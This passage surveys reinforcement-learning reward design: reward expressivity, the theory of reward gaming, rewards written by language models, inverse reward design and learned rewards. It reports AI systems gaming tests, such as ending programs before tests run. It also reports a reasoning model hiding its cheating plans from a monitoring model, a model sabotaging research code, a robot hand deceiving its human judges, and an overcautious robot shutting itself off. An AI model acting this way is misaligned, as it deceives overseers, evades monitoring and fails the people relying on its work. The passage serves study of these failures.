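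The study reports that 68% of the participants who had tried more than one reward, and whose rewards worked in the easier layouts, overfitted their rewards to the learning method they had chosen. This figure is less reliable than the count of invalid rewards because the threshold for overfitting was low. A participant counted as overfitting if, with any of three learning methods, any earlier reward beat the final one by 20,000 steps over 5,000 runs, or 4 steps per 200-step run. The study also covers only one toy task.

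### Behaviour that no reward per step can express

An ordinary reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the latest step. Such a reward can't express the goal from the first section, finishing within ten steps, unless the agent can see a clock. David Abel and colleagues found simpler cases in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021).

A robot passes the same two junctions repeatedly, and its owner wants it to turn the same way at both but doesn't mind which way. So "always left" and "always right" should both be best policies, and "left at the first, right at the second" should not. No Markov reward can achieve this. If "always left" and "always right" are both best, then at each junction both turns lead to the highest possible return, so turning left at one and right at the other is just as good.

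The robot needs to remember which way it turned before. If the state records this, the designer can penalise a change of direction. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient procedures that find a suitable Markov reward for a small, fully known environment, or show that none exists.

This limit explains few of the failures above. Leike and colleagues' hidden scores are rewards per step, and so is the number of steps without hunger. In those cases a correct reward existed, but the agent received a different one.

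### When can an agent game a reward?

A designer who can't write the exact reward might hope to write one that is incomplete but never misleading. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) examines when this is possible. The paper defines gaming in terms of a proxy, the reward the agent actually receives. An agent can game the proxy if some change of policy raises expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward.

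Suppose a cleaning robot chooses among three programs, and the proxy counts only the kitchen:

| Program | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the kitchen and bathroom | 1 | 3 |

No switch from one row to another raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, but such a switch is possible if the robot can choose at random. For example, a robot that cleans both rooms nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.9 on the proxy and 2.7 on the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning only the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 1 and its true return falls to 1.

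Skalse and his co-authors prove that when the agent can use every random policy in a fixed environment, some change of policy raises the expected return under the proxy reward and lowers it under the true reward. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the case in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Expected return under either reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Outside those exceptions, if the agent can shift these frequencies a little in any direction, some small shift raises one sum and lowers the other.

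The theorem is less restrictive than it may seem. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward but that the agent cannot game. The definition also counts any bad switch between two policies, even one that training would never make. In the table, cleaning both rooms is still among the proxy's best policies. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how much an agent would lose by following the proxy.

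Language-model developers face this problem when they use automatic tests as a proxy for working code. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), OpenAI researchers describe a reasoning model that learned during training to pass the tests without solving the tasks, for instance by ending the program before all the tests had run. It often wrote its plan in its reasoning, where a second model could spot it. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed such plans. Because the penalty applied to what the second model could read, the reasoning model learned under strong pressure to leave the plan out of its reasoning, and it went on cheating.

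Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports that as a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, and in some it tried to sabotage research code. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat and trained it on tasks from their own training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there prevented most of the bad behavior outside the coding tasks, though the model still cheated on them. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge and picked the tasks, the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

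### Rewards written by language models

A language model can also write the reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to write shaping terms as short programs for grid tasks like those with the wall and the lava. They found two common faults. One, which they call *reward flooding*, occurs when small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One program gave the agent 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. In the other, the model misunderstood the task's software, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Shaping terms that were too weak to help were less common.

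Their repair method briefly trains an agent on the reward the language model wrote, then checks the results against simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without doing the task. The model then revises its reward, up to three times, before the full training run. The table gives average success rates at the end of training.

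| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After repair | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Search a corridor of rooms for a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Cross a strip of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

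On the last two tasks, agents did best with no shaping at all.

The instructions for repairing rewards listed common mistakes, but the instructions for first attempts did not, so Wang and colleagues tested how much the list helped. When the model saw only the scores, with no list and no warnings, success fell to 68.6% on the first task and 11.5% on the second. With the list but no specific warnings, it was 87.6% and 70.7%. They then added the list to the instructions for first attempts and compared the resulting rewards with repaired versions, using three language models on two tasks. The effect of repair ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing two rewards, keeping the better one and revising it twice did at least as well as diagnosing mistakes, with the same amount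 of training. The evidence for warning the model about common mistakes is therefore better than the evidence for diagnosing each one.

The diagnosis can also do harm. Simulated running has no success condition, so its success rate is always zero, and the rule flagged cheating every time. The language model then removed shaping that had been working. On the one-legged Hopper, agents with no shaping and the same total training scored 882, compared with 525 after the repair.

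### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, leave the writing to people and change how the agent reads the result. Designers usually picture particular situations and choose a reward that works in those. The agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and ask which intentions would have led a designer to write it:

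P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended, training situations) × P(intended)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is what the agent believed beforehand.

A designer might test a delivery robot only indoors, with a reward of 10 for a delivery and a penalty of 1 per step. Outdoors, the robot comes to a flower bed. The designer might consider trampling the flowers harmless or count it as a loss of 20. The robot can't infer which from the reward, because no test included flowers and the designer would have written the same reward either way. If the robot thinks the two are equally likely, trampling loses 10 on average, so a detour that adds six steps is better. An agent that took the written reward literally would walk through the flowers.

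Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent plan cautiously when the designers' possible intentions conflict, and report that this can reduce side effects and reward gaming. But caution can also stop the agent from doing its task. If the only detour takes 12 steps, a robot that plans for the worst case switches itself off and delivers nothing, because it rates both routes as worse. The same reasoning would stop it at an unfamiliar doormat. Leike and colleagues call the results promising, but note that they come from toy problems and that the choice of cautious policy matters, much as the choice of baseline does for side-effect penalties. The agent also needs some way to represent flowers as something that might matter.

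Booth and colleagues' study supports the starting assumption, since most of their participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts and about half failed in the hardest. But it also suggests a problem with the inference, which relies on designers choosing rewards based on the behaviour those rewards produce. Many participants instead graded situations one at a time. An agent that misjudges how people choose rewards will draw the wrong conclusions from them.

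### Learning the reward from human judgements

People who can't write a reward can often say which of two runs is better. A program can fit a reward to many such judgements, commonly by assuming that

P(a person prefers run A to run B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(return of A − return of B))

If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the fitted return for A is 1 higher than for B. Nobody has to choose a weight for comfort or work out how the numbers add up. Leike and colleagues point out that if the learned reward matched what people want, the faults on their boards would disappear.

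A utility function learned from human judgements probably won't match what designers want everywhere. It can be wrong in situations that people have seldom judged, and an agent that maximises it may end up in those situations. People can also be fooled when they judge an agent's behaviour. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgements, had learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to grasp it. Designers also still need a way to check the learned function. Knox and colleagues know of no way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true utility function, though most of their tests for handwritten rewards, including the crash-rate calculation, also work on learned ones.

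### The case for careful engineering

For a bounded task, designers arguably need better habits more than a new theory. They can discover that a driving reward scores a crash above a parked car by calculating the totals for two imagined trips, without training an agent. In Hungry Thirsty, the designer could have given 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Booth and colleagues compared 107 rewards, mostly invented by their participants, and this one worked best with both PPO and A2C. Agents trained with people's handwritten shaping rewards solved the key-and-door task every time.

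Knox and colleagues turn such habits into a checklist. It includes keeping shaping separate from the task reward, comparing how the reward ranks a few runs with how people would rank them, looking for items that are missing or counted twice, and checking whether the reward encourages any odd behaviour. They still allow trial and error for tuning a shaping term, or when the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's view of what the task is.

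Software can help designers check a reward for flaws. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of runs, but warns that the measure will mislead if the person's stated preferences aren't their real ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for test situations likely to expose a flaw. With a simulated designer, the program led to better rewards than random tests or tests that only looked difficult. In one case, it revealed a flaw by testing a self-driving car on a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the car crashed.

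That example is also a reason not to rely on tests, because few people would have thought to test such an easy road. Leike and colleagues point out that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none. How much this matters depends on the harm an undiscovered fault would do. It matters less for a parcel robot, because its owner can switch it off after the first broken vase and correct the reward.

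*Reward function design*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad, human-like abilities. If such a system has a fault, its designers might not get a second attempt. The writer accepts that even a good reward for such a system may have settings that designers can find only by trial and error. But tuning can only choose among the rewards that the formula allows, and the writer thinks nobody yet has a formula with even one safe choice of settings.
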